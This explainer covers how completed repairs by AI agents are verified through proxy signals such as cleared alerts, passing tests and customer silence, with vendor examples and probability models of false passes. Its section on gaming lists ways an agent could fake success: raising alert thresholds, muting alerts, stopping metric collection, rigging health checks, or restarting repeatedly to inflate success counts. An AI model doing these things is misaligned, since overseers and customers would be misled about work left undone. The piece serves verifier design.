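# Proxy metrics for verifying an AI agent's completed work, and how they can be gamed

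## Signals, faults and what it means to verify a fix

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Companies and laboratories have begun to give agents repair work, such as restarting a web service that has stopped responding, undoing a bad network setting or patching a bug. Because it is rarely possible to observe directly that a problem is gone, checking a repair relies on a proxy, which is a measurement that is easier to observe, such as a drop in the error rate or a passing test. These proxies are often right, but they can also indicate success when nothing was repaired.

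### The repair loop

Automated repair is a loop of four steps. Monitoring software detects a problem, and the agent diagnoses the likely cause and acts on it. A procedure called the verifier then checks the system again and uses the observations to classify it as fixed or not fixed. The measure the verifier relies on is called the success signal.

Some control loops have no separate step for verifying a fix. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on how the company's reliability engineers manage large services, lists four actions: measure the service, compare the result with a target, work out what action would meet the target, and take it. The loop verifies a fix only when it repeats and measures the service again. If latency (the time a service takes to respond) is back under its target, the loop requires no further action. The same measure is therefore used to detect the problem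 and to confirm the fix, and anything it doesn't cover goes unexamined.

Engineers at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory, recommend keeping separate records of the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorised execution and the verified recovery (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*). A command can run to completion without fixing the fault, so verifying recovery requires a fresh observation of the affected service, checked against an explicit acceptance criterion. The advice draws on their experience running agents at the facility, but they have not measured how often autonomous repairs succeed.

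### Fault, symptom, mitigation, repair

A fault is the underlying defect, such as a wrong setting, a bug or a failed disk. A symptom is what users or monitoring tools see because of it. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* describes the difference as two questions: what's broken, and why? In one of its examples, a website returns errors because its database servers refuse connections. In another, anyone can read private content because a software update dropped the access rules. In the second case, every page may load quickly and without an error, so a check on speed or errors would find nothing wrong.

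Whether a problem is a symptom or a cause depends on the observer. Slow database reads are a symptom to the engineer who runs the database and a cause to the one who runs the website that relies on it. To decide where to stop searching for the fault, engineers can use Google's definition of a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event won't happen again in the same way. Google adds that one incident can have several root causes.

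Mitigation restores service, whether or not the fault is still there. Repair removes the fault and the damage it did. When customers can't pay, an engineer should mitigate first to get the shop working, then look for the bug. But if a verifier can't tell the two apart and records a mitigation as a repair, the result is a false pass, meaning that the success signal indicates "fixed" when the problem is not solved.

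### The families of signal

The crudest signal is a process health check. A monitoring program checks whether a process is running, or sends it a small request and waits for HTTP status code 200, which means success. A server can return that code with the wrong content, and Google notes that only an end-to-end test of the whole service will detect this error.

An alert is a notification meant for a human. Monitoring software raises it when a condition is met, such as errors above 1% for five minutes, and clears it when the condition no longer holds. Checking the condition requires data, and Du and colleagues warn that an empty error log should not count as a sign of health when the path that collects the errors is down.

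Service level indicators measure aspects of a service that affect its users, such as error rate or response time. Even these are often proxies. Delay in the user's browser is usually what matters, but Google says engineers can sometimes measure delay only at the server. According to an article in ACM Queue, Gmail's web client could not record delay on the user's side at launch, so the team relied on server data, and response times "seemed quite acceptable". Averages can also hide changes that affect users. In one example from Google, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds while 5% of requests take 20 times as long, and an alert on the average would miss large changes in that slow group over a day.

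User-experience scores measure performance from the user's end, such as how long a page takes to become usable. They may combine several measurements into one number, so a good result on one component can offset a bad one on another.

Other verifiers count a fix as successful if the user doesn't complain again or nobody reopens the support ticket. This is easy to record but hard to interpret, because the user may be satisfied, may have found a way round the problem, or may have left. People who leave don't file tickets, and Google mentions evidence that delays above a certain length drive people away.

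The usual signal for program code is a test, which runs the changed code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the expected one. A pass is evidence that the code works on those inputs. How much evidence it gives about other inputs depends on who chose the tested ones and how well.

The last signal is the agent's own report that the job is done. Under Du and colleagues' division of responsibilities, this report does not certify completion.

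### An acceptance rule, symbol by symbol

Most verifiers apply some rule to signals like these, and it helps to see one written out. Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, designs a self-healing system for small devices that run neural networks close to their sensors. When such a device misbehaves, a controller estimates the cause and picks an action: switch to another sensor, change the model or its numerical precision, adjust the processor's operating point, reset the chip that runs the network, or move the computation to a remote server. Then it watches for a fixed period and computes

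$$\chi_t = \mathbb{I}\left[\bar{L}^v_t \le L_{\max},\ \bar{E}^v_t \le E_{\max},\ \bar{Q}^v_t \ge Q_{\min},\ \bar{R}^v_t \le R_{\max}\right]$$

The indicator 𝕀 equals 1 if every condition in the brackets holds and 0 if any fails. The subscript *t* numbers the decision interval in which the controller acted. The superscript *v* marks the verification window, which is the *H*ᵥ intervals that follow. It is more generally called the validation window, the time after a fix during which someone or something watches the system before certifying it. *L* is latency from input to answer, *E* is the energy the device consumes per interval, *Q* is the quality of the network's output for the application, and *R* is the residual risk. *Q* has a minimum allowed value, and the other three have maximums. A bar over a letter means a statistic over the window, chosen beforehand. It need not be an average; for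 latency it could be the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of the readings do not exceed. If χ is 0, the controller rolls back, tries another action or escalates.

Two of these quantities depend on proxies themselves. A device in the field has no correct answers to check against, so it has to estimate *Q* from substitutes such as the network's confidence or the consistency of its outputs, and a network that is confident but wrong could pass. *R* combines the probability and severity of unresolved disturbances, so it is only as reliable as the diagnosis behind it.

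The formula also doesn't match the sentence that introduces it. In that sentence, Darvishi accepts a recovery only if the service limits hold and the evidence of the diagnosed disturbance has fallen sufficiently, but the formula has no term for the second condition. *R* comes closest, since it counts unresolved disturbances, but a ceiling on *R* doesn't require the evidence to fall. If a disturbance looks mild, *R* can stay under the ceiling throughout, even though the disturbance is still likely.

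Later in the paper, the rule gains two checks. The device must be in the configuration the controller ordered, and a check specific to the action must confirm its physical effect. After a switch of sensors, for example, the new sensor must be delivering acceptable data. Darvishi explicitly drops the condition about the disturbance because a bypass can restore service while the physical fault remains. That is sensible for a device that has to keep working, but it means that χ = 1 certifies a mitigation, which may not be a repair.

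### Five ways to a false pass

Suppose a web shop runs an order service with 8 gigabytes of memory (the figures are invented). A bug makes the service keep a little data from every request and never release it, which programmers call a memory leak. Just after starting, the service uses 2 gigabytes, and under steady traffic it gains half a gigabyte an hour. After ten hours, its memory use passes 7 gigabytes, which slows responses and triggers an alert. Two hours later, it reaches 8 gigabytes and the operating system kills the process.

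The agent restarts the service, which brings temporary relief. Memory falls to 2 gigabytes, responses are fast again and the alert clears within minutes. Customers are better off, but the bug remains, and the alert will fire again in about ten hours.

**Recovery without the agent.** Suppose the agent changes a database setting unrelated to the memory leak. Shortly afterwards, the process reaches its memory limit and crashes, and its supervising software restarts it automatically. The success signal correctly shows that the service has improved, but it counts the improvement as a result of the agent's change when the restart caused it. Only a comparison with what would have happened without the agent could expose this error.

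A badly timed check can miss a fault. It can run too early, because a copy that has just started and has no customers yet will respond quickly whatever is wrong with its code. It can also end too soon, as a 30-minute check after the restart would here, because this leak takes ten hours to slow responses. Even a longer check can miss the leak if the statistic is badly chosen. Ten and a half hours after the restart, the service has been slow for only half an hour. If traffic is even, just under 5% of requests have been slow, so the 95th percentile for the whole period still looks healthy.

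Watching memory instead of response time would shorten the wait, because the half-gigabyte growth is visible after the first hour. Google similarly distinguishes white-box monitoring, which uses data from inside a system and can catch a problem before it occurs, from black-box monitoring, which tests outward behaviour and is "fairly useless" for problems that have not yet occurred. Healthy services also use more memory as they warm up, so an hour of growth is at most a strong hint of a problem.

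**Hidden damage.** When the service restarted, it lost 40 orders that it had accepted but not yet saved. Response time and error rate don't reveal this loss, because they describe the requests arriving now and the 40 customers had already received a success message. Even with a perfect patch for the leak, the pass would be false and the repair incomplete, because those orders would still be missing. To find the loss, a verifier would have to compare accepted orders with saved ones.

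The agent could change the signal itself. It could raise the alert's threshold from one second to ten, mute the alert, stop the program that collects the measurements, or make the health check return "OK" without checking the rest of the service. Any of these can make the signal pass while customers wait as long as before.

The five overlap in practice. A restart followed by a short window combines temporary relief with bad timing, and it may also lose orders. They are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. A longer window can catch a leak that has yet to fill the memory, but finding lost orders requires checking the orders themselves.

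### Honest error and gaming

Temporary relief, unaided recovery, bad timing and hidden damage can all mislead a verifier even when the agent has made its best attempt. The restart looked like a fix, and the measurements were consistent with one. Gaming, also called reward hacking, means satisfying the success signal by a route its designers did not intend. The agent may choose such a route in a particular case, or training may have favoured whatever makes the signal pass. Training can have this effect without the agent planning to deceive anyone. If training rewards cleared alerts, and restarts clear alerts, the agent will tend to restart things.

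The outcome is a poor guide to whether an agent made an honest error or gamed the metric. An agent that restarts a leaking service without access to the memory graph has made an honest error. If it had already identified the leak and still reported the service as fixed after the restart, it was gaming the metric. The alert history would be identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to look at what information the agent had and what it reported.

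Changing a signal is not always gaming. Google describes how alerts for Bigtable, its data storage system, once fired so often that engineers spent their time sorting through them and missed the few that mattered. The team temporarily relaxed the performance target and switched off the email alerts, which gave them time to fix the underlying problems. An agent that made the same changes and then closed the ticket would have gamed the signal, but the Bigtable team knew the problems remained and kept working on them. An automatic restart of our order service every eight hours would be a borderline case. It would hold memory at or below 6 gigabytes, so the alert would never fire again. The restart may be a reasonable mitigation if it is declared as one, but recording it as a repair would create a false pass that could last for years.

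Goodhart's law summarizes the general problem: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart did not coin that wording, which McIntyre (2000) credits to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin. Later writers have split the law into several variants. Goodhart's original version concerned money. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls that his work at the Bank of England found a stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used that finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on credit in 1971. Within a couple of years of his estimate, the relationship had broken down for the Bank's preferred measure of money. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart thinks much of the cause was that banks, now free to compete, offered far more attractive deposits.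 Some borrowers could arguably even profit by taking out loans and depositing the money straight away, which increased the measured total without financing anything.

He noticed the same pattern abroad, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. In 1975 he made this a joking footnote for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, saying that once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, "that regularity will collapse". A cleared alert can fail as evidence in the same way. It is fair evidence of a repair as long as alerts clear because people have fixed things, but that history is little evidence of what an agent has done when it is rewarded for clearing the alert.

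## How deployed products decide that an automated fix worked

Several companies sell agents that make repairs and then certify them, and the products' manuals define what counts as fixed. A manual is good evidence of the rule a product applies, but it doesn't show how often the rule is right.

### Network repairs

Marvis is the AI assistant in Mist, a system from Juniper (now part of HPE) for managing an organisation's wired and wireless networks. An administrator can allow Marvis to fix certain problems without asking, which Juniper calls self-driving. One of these problems is a stuck port, where traffic between a network switch and a device such as a camera suddenly departs from its usual pattern. Marvis "bounces" the port by switching it off and on again. According to Juniper's *Self-Driving Marvis Actions*, it then sets the issue's status to "Marvis Self Driven" and monitors the issue.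 If the issue doesn't recur during a set validation period, the status becomes "AI Validated". If it does, Marvis reopens it. After three unsuccessful bounces, Marvis stops, sets the status to "Open" and lists what it tried, so that a technician can check whether the device itself has broken.

The validation time depends on the type of issue. Juniper's *Marvis Actions* lists 15 minutes for a Wi-Fi access point that has gone offline, 30 minutes for a stuck port, a day for failed address lookups, seven days for a bad cable and 30 days for an access point whose radios keep failing. Juniper doesn't explain how it chose these intervals, and at least one looks short. The validation time for a flapping port, which repeatedly loses and regains its connection, is 30 minutes, yet Juniper says Marvis may need hours or even days to detect one that flaps slowly. A port that drops once every two hours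 could pass a 30-minute check without being fixed. Marvis doesn't repair flapping ports itself, but it checks people's repairs in the same way.

Juniper describes a validated issue in two ways. *About the Marvis Actions Page*, in Juniper's guide for its routers, calls an issue "fully resolved" if it doesn't recur during the whole interval. The glossary to the list of validation times is more careful, saying that a user may have fixed the issue or that the symptoms "might not be observed anymore". The second description fits the procedure better, because Marvis also validates an issue that an administrator has only marked "In Progress" if it doesn't detect the issue during the interval. A problem that went away on its own would therefore get the same label as one that somebody repaired.

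How reliably "AI Validated" indicates a repair depends heavily on the action that came before it. If an access point runs the wrong firmware version, Marvis upgrades it and then checks the version. This tests for the fault directly, so a pass means the fault is fixed. The label is less reliable for network loops, which occur when someone plugs in a cable that leads the network back into itself, so data circulates and crowds out other traffic. Marvis responds by disabling the port, which Juniper says should stay disabled until an administrator physically removes the cable and switches the port back on. But Marvis detects loops from rapid changes in the network's layout, and a disabled port can't cause any. Thirty minutes without a new detection are therefore almost guaranteed, and under the published rule the issue can become "AI Validated" with the cable still plugged in.

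Marvis also responds to an unauthorised DHCP server (a machine that assigns network addresses without permission) by disabling the port, which leaves the server in place. Both actions are sensible mitigations, but the dashboard gives them the same status as the firmware upgrade.

### Cloud services

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for looking after services on its Azure cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running. Microsoft describes a fixed sequence in which the agent diagnoses the problem, picks an action, checks its permissions, acts or asks for approval, and verifies that the fix worked.

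Microsoft's illustration of this sequence closely resembles the leaking order service described earlier. At 3:47 a.m., an alert fires for high memory use. The agent finds memory use at 94% after two hours of growth and no recent software changes. It also retrieves a similar incident from January 2026 that a restart "resolved". The engineer on call approves another restart. Memory use falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved.

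Microsoft doesn't say why memory was growing, so the cause may not have been a leak. But a restart lowers memory use almost regardless of the cause, which makes the 42% reading poor evidence that the cause is gone. The agent also treats the January incident as a reason to restart, though it could equally be a sign that the last restart only fixed the problem temporarily. Microsoft mentions no waiting period between the restart and the verdict.

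A wrong verdict on a fix can affect later incidents. Microsoft's *Incident response* says that the agent remembers a fix when it works and draws on that memory the next time. If "works" means only that a reading improved after the action, the agent will also remember and draw on fixes that were wrongly judged successful.

The same product can also make real repairs. In a Microsoft demonstration described in *Azure Monitor in Azure SRE Agent* (Suri, 2026), the team deliberately gave a test application the wrong database password. The agent removed the fault by finding the rejected password in the logs, fetching and storing the correct one, and restarting the application's containers so that they would use it.

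In the demonstration, the alert rule ran every five minutes, searched the last 15 minutes of logs for database errors, and fired if it found any. A cleared alert therefore means only that 15 minutes of logs contain no matching line. Such an alert can keep firing for about 15 minutes after a perfect fix, because the old errors are still in the search window. It can also clear because the application has stopped writing logs.

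Azure's monitoring system can close an alert automatically once the condition that triggered it no longer holds. Suri recommends turning this setting off for faults that persist until someone fixes them, such as a wrong password, and on for faults that clear on their own, such as a brief traffic spike. This is reasonable advice, but the engineer has to know in advance which kind of fault will set off the alert, and that is often what the investigation has to find out.

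Microsoft adds a second verdict when an investigation's conversation thread completes, an automated "Intent Met" score from 1 to 5. Microsoft's *Track Incident Value* defines a 5 as exceeding expectations, a 4 as finishing the work "with clear evidence of satisfaction", a 3 as solving only part of the problem or waiting for a user, and a 1 as failing to address the objective at all. Microsoft doesn't mention rescoring a thread if the fault later returns. The dashboard average also mixes incidents with scheduled jobs such as routine health checks, so a run of easy jobs could raise the average even if the quality of repairs didn't improve.

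### Silencing an alert as an approved action

Resolve AI sells an agent that investigates failures in running software and proposes responses. Its *Mitigation Actions* includes reverting a suspect code change as an example, but lists only silencing or snoozing an alert under supported action types. If the agent proposes silencing an alert for 60 minutes, for example, a person has to approve the proposal before a separate program carries it out. The team can revoke the silence at any time.

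Muting an alert can be legitimate, as it was for Google's Bigtable team. Muting stops the notification but doesn't fix the fault. Most monitoring systems keep recording measurements while an alert is muted, so an engineer who looks at the graph can still see the problem.

Resolve AI rates silencing an alert as low risk because the team can undo it. That rating doesn't account for what the team could miss during the hour of silence, such as a second fault that would have set off the same alert. The company's dashboard reports the share of proposals that people approved, which doesn't show whether the silences were harmless.

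Resolve AI doesn't claim that silencing an alert fixes the problem. But if another program closes tickets when notifications stop, an approved silence will close the ticket even if the problem remains. A verifier that checks the underlying error rate avoids this.

### Canary releases and rollback

Many faults come from new versions of the software, so release systems have their own verifier. In a canary release, the system sends a small share of traffic, perhaps 5%, to the new version while the old version handles the rest. Software compares the two versions' error rates and response times. Because both run at the same time, a sudden rush of customers affects both and mostly cancels out of the comparison. If the new version does clearly worse, the system rolls back, returning all traffic to the old version. Otherwise it raises the new version's share in steps until it reaches 100%.

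A standard canary protects users from bad releases, but it doesn't show that a release fixed anything. Suppose an agent writes a patch for the order service's memory leak and the patch does nothing. The canary leaks memory as fast as the old version, so the comparison finds no deterioration and the release goes through. To verify a fix, the rule would have to require an improvement in the symptom the patch was meant to fix.

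The comparison could still mislead if the canary and the old copies started at different times. Suppose a newly started canary uses 2 gigabytes of memory, while old copies that have run for eight hours use 6. A useless patch would then appear to have cut memory use. To avoid this, a few copies of the old version can be restarted at the same moment as the canary and used for the comparison.

Rollback is one of the most dependable mitigations for faults that a release introduced. If errors stop as soon as the old version returns, that is decent evidence that the release caused them. But the bug is still in the source code and will come back with the next release unless someone removes it. Any damaged records the new version wrote also stay in the database.

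Microsoft has published a simpler setup built on Azure SRE Agent. One sub-agent records response times every 15 minutes as a baseline. When a new version goes live, another sub-agent compares current response times with that baseline and takes corrective action automatically. Comparing before with after is easier to set up than running two versions side by side, but it can't separate the effect of the release from normal changes in traffic during the day, which can make a good release look bad or hide a bad one.

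### Experience scores and missing complaints

Some signals are meant to reflect the user's experience more closely. Software that manages an organisation's laptops and phones often computes a digital employee experience score from readings such as start-up time, application crashes and network quality, and some products add staff survey answers. After an automated fix, the score can indicate whether an employee's machine runs better than before.

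A single overall score can also improve while the reported problem gets worse. Suppose an employee complains about crashes, and the score is the plain average of two components (again with invented numbers). An agent clears out the programs that launch at start-up, which raises the start-up component from 50 to 90, while the crash component falls from 80 to 60. The overall score rises from 65 to 75 even though the crashes have got worse. A verifier for that complaint should check only the crash component.

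IT departments have traditionally relied on counting complaints. Juniper's *Goodbye reacting to trouble tickets, hello proactive AI with Digital Experience Twinning* warns that this can be inaccurate, because exasperated users sometimes stop filing tickets after several failed attempts to correct a problem. Juniper gives no figures and was announcing a competing method, software that simulates users' connections to find faults before people encounter them. Still, the mechanism is plausible. If each failed fix makes users less likely to complain again, a lack of complaints is least reliable as evidence of a fix for the problems that have resisted repair the longest.

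### Paying for silence

Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by Fin, its AI customer service agent, and a customer's silence can count as a resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as confirmed when the customer writes something like "that helped", and as assumed when the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. For companies that use Fin with another firm's support software, Intercom assumes a resolution after 24 hours of silence, according to *Fin pricing*.

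Intercom counts a customer's silence after Fin's answer as a resolution. It acknowledges that this includes frustrated customers who just leave, and it charges for these assumed resolutions. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer ignored. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for help, even in another billing period, Intercom deducts the charge. As written, the refund doesn't cover customers who telephone instead or go to a competitor, so their cases still count as resolutions.

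Sher writes that Intercom doesn't charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human. But according to the same article, a company using Intercom can turn on a setting that asks these customers for more information, and if the customer doesn't reply, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

Zendesk, a competitor, has a stricter rule for billing. Under the tiers it introduced on 18 May 2026, once 72 hours pass without a follow-up from the customer, a language model checks the conversation to determine whether the agent satisfied the request. If the conversation passes, Zendesk bills for it as a "Verified resolution"; otherwise it counts as a "Contained resolution", which is free. TechRadar's *Zendesk links AI pricing to verified resolution outcomes* reports Zendesk's promise of independent verification, though the model belongs to Zendesk, which also sends the bill.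 The model also evaluates only the text of the conversation, so a conversation could pass if the agent told the customer that a refund was on its way but the money never arrived.

Silence still counts towards Zendesk's headline figure. Let *V* be the number of verified conversations, *C* contained ones, *A* those that a human finished after help from the agent, and *U* those in which the agent offered nothing beyond small talk or system replies. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the automated resolution rate changed as follows:

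$$\frac{V}{U+A+C+V} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{C+V}{U+A+C+V}$$

If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified, 200 contained, 300 finished by a human and 100 unassisted, the old rate is 40% and the new one is 60%, although the agent has done nothing differently. Zendesk warned customers to expect an increase, and it is recalculating up to two years of history to keep the trend line consistent. But the new numerator includes conversations that Zendesk's model did not verify. Zendesk warns elsewhere that a bot without true resolutions is "scaling false success quickly", and the contained category could hide this problem.

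Juniper, Microsoft, Intercom and Zendesk give no error rate in their documentation for any of these certificates, meaning the share of certified fixes that later turned out not to have solved the problem. Some of the relevant data exists. Juniper's *HPE Marvis Actions Overview* says that the company collects users' feedback on whether actions worked, for internal use. If Intercom published its deductions for returning customers, they would give a minimum error rate.

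The closest thing to a measurement is a customer's comment under Zendesk's launch announcement, James (2024), *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* The customer tested about 100 real tickets and found that about 30% "were indeed not auto-resolved". Zendesk was using an earlier rule at the time. It counted an automatic reply that suggested help articles as a resolution if the requester clicked on an article and nobody wrote a public reply for 72 hours. In the customer's example, someone sends a request early on Thursday and looks at the suggested article, which doesn't help. The support team is busy and doesn't answer until Monday morning, more than 72 hours later, so the ticket counts as an automated resolution.

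A Zendesk employee replied that more than 90% of tickets are resolved within 72 hours and that the team would review the rule. The customer's test shows how an ordinary backlog could produce many false passes, but it can't support an estimate for today's products because it comes from one anonymous customer and was run under an old definition. Even an apparent confirmation may not have come from a person. Other customers in the thread reported tickets that closed as if the user had clicked "Yes, close my request" when the user had not. One suspected that email software was opening the links automatically, but another had checked and ruled that out in their own case.

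### The case for restoring service first

Engineers still have a strong reason to rely on health signals during an outage. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells them to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause first: "Stopping the bleeding should be your first priority". It advises them to make the system work as well as it can under the circumstances, for example by diverting traffic from a broken group of servers, rejecting some requests so that the rest get through, or turning off parts of the service to reduce the load.

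None of these actions requires knowing the cause, and judging whether they worked shouldn't require it either. Error rates and response times work well for this because monitoring software already collects them, they change within minutes, and they are close to what users experience. Requiring an agent to prove the root cause before it acts, or before anyone accepts that service is back, would keep customers waiting during the investigation. Google's *Incident Management Guide* recommends automating parts of this work, including suggestions for mitigating actions, so that the engineers on duty can focus on solving the problem.

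The argument covers the decision to restore service, but not the decision to stop looking for the fault. Google's *Practices* notes that making a problem go away "doesn't necessarily mean fixing it once and for all". Marking the incident resolved removes the reason to keep looking. A restart can also make the search harder, because it wipes the memory contents that would have revealed a leak.

Microsoft's *Track incident value* defines "Mitigated by agent" as incidents that the agent resolved autonomously, and calls it "the core ROI metric" (return on investment). An agent may be able to raise this number by leaving the cause of an incident in place. For example, an order service might have a leak that sets off an alert about ten hours after every restart. Suri explains that an alert opens a new investigation if the previous one for the same rule has closed. If the agent restarts the service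 and closes the investigation each time, a week produces 16 or 17 incidents and apparently as many successes, whereas removing the leak on the first day would have produced one.

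## Theory: when a passing check is weak evidence of a fix

The vendors' manuals give no error rate for certified fixes, but basic probability shows that it depends on the quality of the check, the agent's own success rate, the number of tries the agent gets, and how long anyone monitors the result afterwards. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

### One attempt

Suppose 40% of an agent's attempts truly fix the problem. The check passes 95% of true fixes and, by mistake, 20% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, 40 are true fixes, of which 38 pass, and 60 are failures, of which 12 pass. A pass therefore means a real fix 76% of the time:

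$$P(\text{fixed}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.40\times0.95}{0.40\times0.95+0.60\times0.20}=\frac{0.38}{0.50}=0.76$$

With the same check, the share of passes that are real fixes depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent fixes only 10% of problems, 35% of passes are real, and if it fixes 80%, 95% are real. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relationship for language models that solve mathematics problems, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong if the solver is weaker. A check's good record on easy incidents therefore doesn't carry over to hard ones, where the agent fails more often.

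Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They took programs that had passed the ordinary tests of two coding benchmarks and ran them against a much larger hidden set of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the hidden tests. They suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile solutions. They may be right, but the arithmetic above would produce some of the gap even if every model's failures were equally hard to catch.

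### Retrying until the check passes

An agent whose fix fails the check will usually try again. Even if the check rejects most wrong fixes, each retry gives another wrong fix a chance to pass.

Suppose the agent can fix 60% of incidents, with a 2/3 chance per attempt, and can't fix the other 40% at all, perhaps because the fault is in a system it has no access to. Its average success rate is still 40%, so with one attempt per incident, 76% of passes are still real fixes. Now suppose it retries until the check passes, with each attempt independent of the last. On a fixable incident, the probability that an attempt is correct and passes is 2/3 × 0.95 = 0.633, and the probability that it is wrong and passes is 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.067. About 90% of passes on these incidents are therefore real fixes (0.633 / 0.700). On an unfixable incident, each attempt has a 20% chance of passing, so it takes five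 attempts on average to get a false pass. With no limit on retries, every incident eventually passes, but the agent has fixed only 0.60 × 0.905 = 54% of them.

| Attempts allowed | Incidents certified | Incidents truly fixed | Certificates that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 76% |
| 2 | 69% | 49% | 72% |
| 3 | 78% | 53% | 68% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| 10 | 96% | 54% | 57% |
| No limit | 100% | 54% | 54% |

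Almost all real fixes come from the first three attempts, and most passes after that are false. A fix that first passes on the fourth attempt is real only about 20% of the time, because most of the incidents still open by then are unfixable. This alone justifies recording the number of attempts next to the verdict.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted at all. With up to *N* attempts on one task, the probability of ending with a right answer is

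$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the check accepts any answer, and it approaches 1 as retries increase. The ratio *a*/*s* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and retries don't improve it. For a whole workload, the formula has to be averaged over tasks of different difficulty. If every incident in the example had the same 40% chance per attempt, unlimited retries would fix 76% of them, but because some are unfixable, the figure is 54%. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

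The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a false pass does. Stroebl et al. gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted between 0 and 8 for each false pass, and did not count the cost of computing. The best number was often below ten, and for weak models with a high penalty it was zero. In the example above, the agent should get two attempts if a false pass does as much harm as a real fix does good, and one attempt if it does twice as much. At four times as much, it would be better not to use the agent with this check.

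These formulas treat attempts as separate drafts, which suits code better than live systems. A coding agent can throw a failed patch away, but a failed network change stays in place until someone undoes it, and it may make the next attempt harder. A retry can also break something that worked, since the check rejects 5% of true fixes. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a condition for when checking and correcting each step of a task helps:

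$$(1-p)\,c\,r > p\,f\,b$$

Here *p* is the chance that a step is initially right, *c* the chance that the check catches an error, and *r* the chance that the agent then repairs it. The chance that the check flags a right step is *f*, and the chance that the agent then breaks that step is *b*. Suppose 95% of steps are initially right. If the check catches 60% of errors and the agent repairs half of those, it fixes 1.5 steps in every hundred. If the check also flags 5% of right steps and the agent breaks 40% of those, it breaks 1.9 steps in every hundred, so it would do better without the check.

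The other doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of *m* wrong attempts passes as 1 − (1 − α)^*m*, where α is the chance that any one of them passes. For an unfixable incident with α at 20%, that is 67% after five attempts. But an agent that sees why it failed can learn what the check accepts, which raises α from one attempt to the next and makes the true figure higher.

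*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) presents a stopping rule for this situation. The rule keeps the expected share of wrong results among the accepted ones below a chosen limit, however the agent adapts during a run. It needs a log of past runs in which someone has established which results were actually right. It compares the check's latest scores with the scores that right and wrong results received in the log, and accepts a result only when the evidence is strong enough. The guarantee assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the logged ones, so a company that retrains its agent would need new labelled runs. For repairs, the company would also have to find out which past fixes held.

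### Repeating the check

Repeating a weak check can make it stronger or weaker, depending on how the results are combined. Suppose a test is flaky, meaning its result varies from run to run, and a failed fix passes 20% of the time while a true fix passes 95% of the time. If a fix must pass three runs out of three, a failed fix is accepted 0.8% of the time (0.2³) and a true fix 86% of the time. If a fix needs to pass only one of up to three runs, a failed fix is accepted 49% of the time.

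*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that, under the second rule, a pipeline that re-runs a test until it passes, without counting the runs, will accept many changes that passed by luck. Re-running is legitimate when an infrastructure failure kept the test from running properly, which is another reason to log each run.

The figure of 0.8% also assumes that the three runs err independently. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models checks whose errors are correlated because each wrong answer has its own probability of passing a check. The first check removes the errors that are easy to catch, so each later check faces a harder mix and removes a smaller share. In one example, half of the answers are right at the outset, a single check misses 30% of errors on average, and the verdicts of two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation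 of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that pass five checks would be right. With the correlation, 95.3% are, so the failure rate is about 20 times what the independent calculation predicts. If the checks never catch some kinds of error, reliability levels off below 100% no matter how many checks there are.

Han tested his method only on simulated data. When checks are strongly correlated, he advises changing the source of evidence. That makes sense for the order service too, because just after a restart, one check of memory growth would add more evidence than another fifty checks of response time.

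### How long to watch

A validation window adds evidence only if the fault would probably have shown itself during the window. Suppose the fault is still there and recurs at random, once a day on average. The chance of seeing nothing for *w* days is

$$P(\text{no recurrence}\mid\text{not fixed})=e^{-\lambda w}$$

where λ is the average number of recurrences per day, here 1. A one-hour window misses the fault 96% of the time, since *e*^(−1/24) = 0.96. To get the miss rate below 5%, the window has to last ln 20 = 3.0 days. In general, someone needs to watch for about three times the average gap between recurrences, which for a weekly fault is three weeks. By that rule, Juniper's 30 minutes for a flapping port is long enough only if the port drops about every ten minutes or more often.

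The chance that a certified fix is false again depends on how often the agent succeeds, not only on the miss rate. If 40% of attempts are real fixes and a real fix always stays quiet, a quiet hour raises the probability of a fix to 41%, a quiet day raises it to 64%, and three quiet days raise it to 93%.

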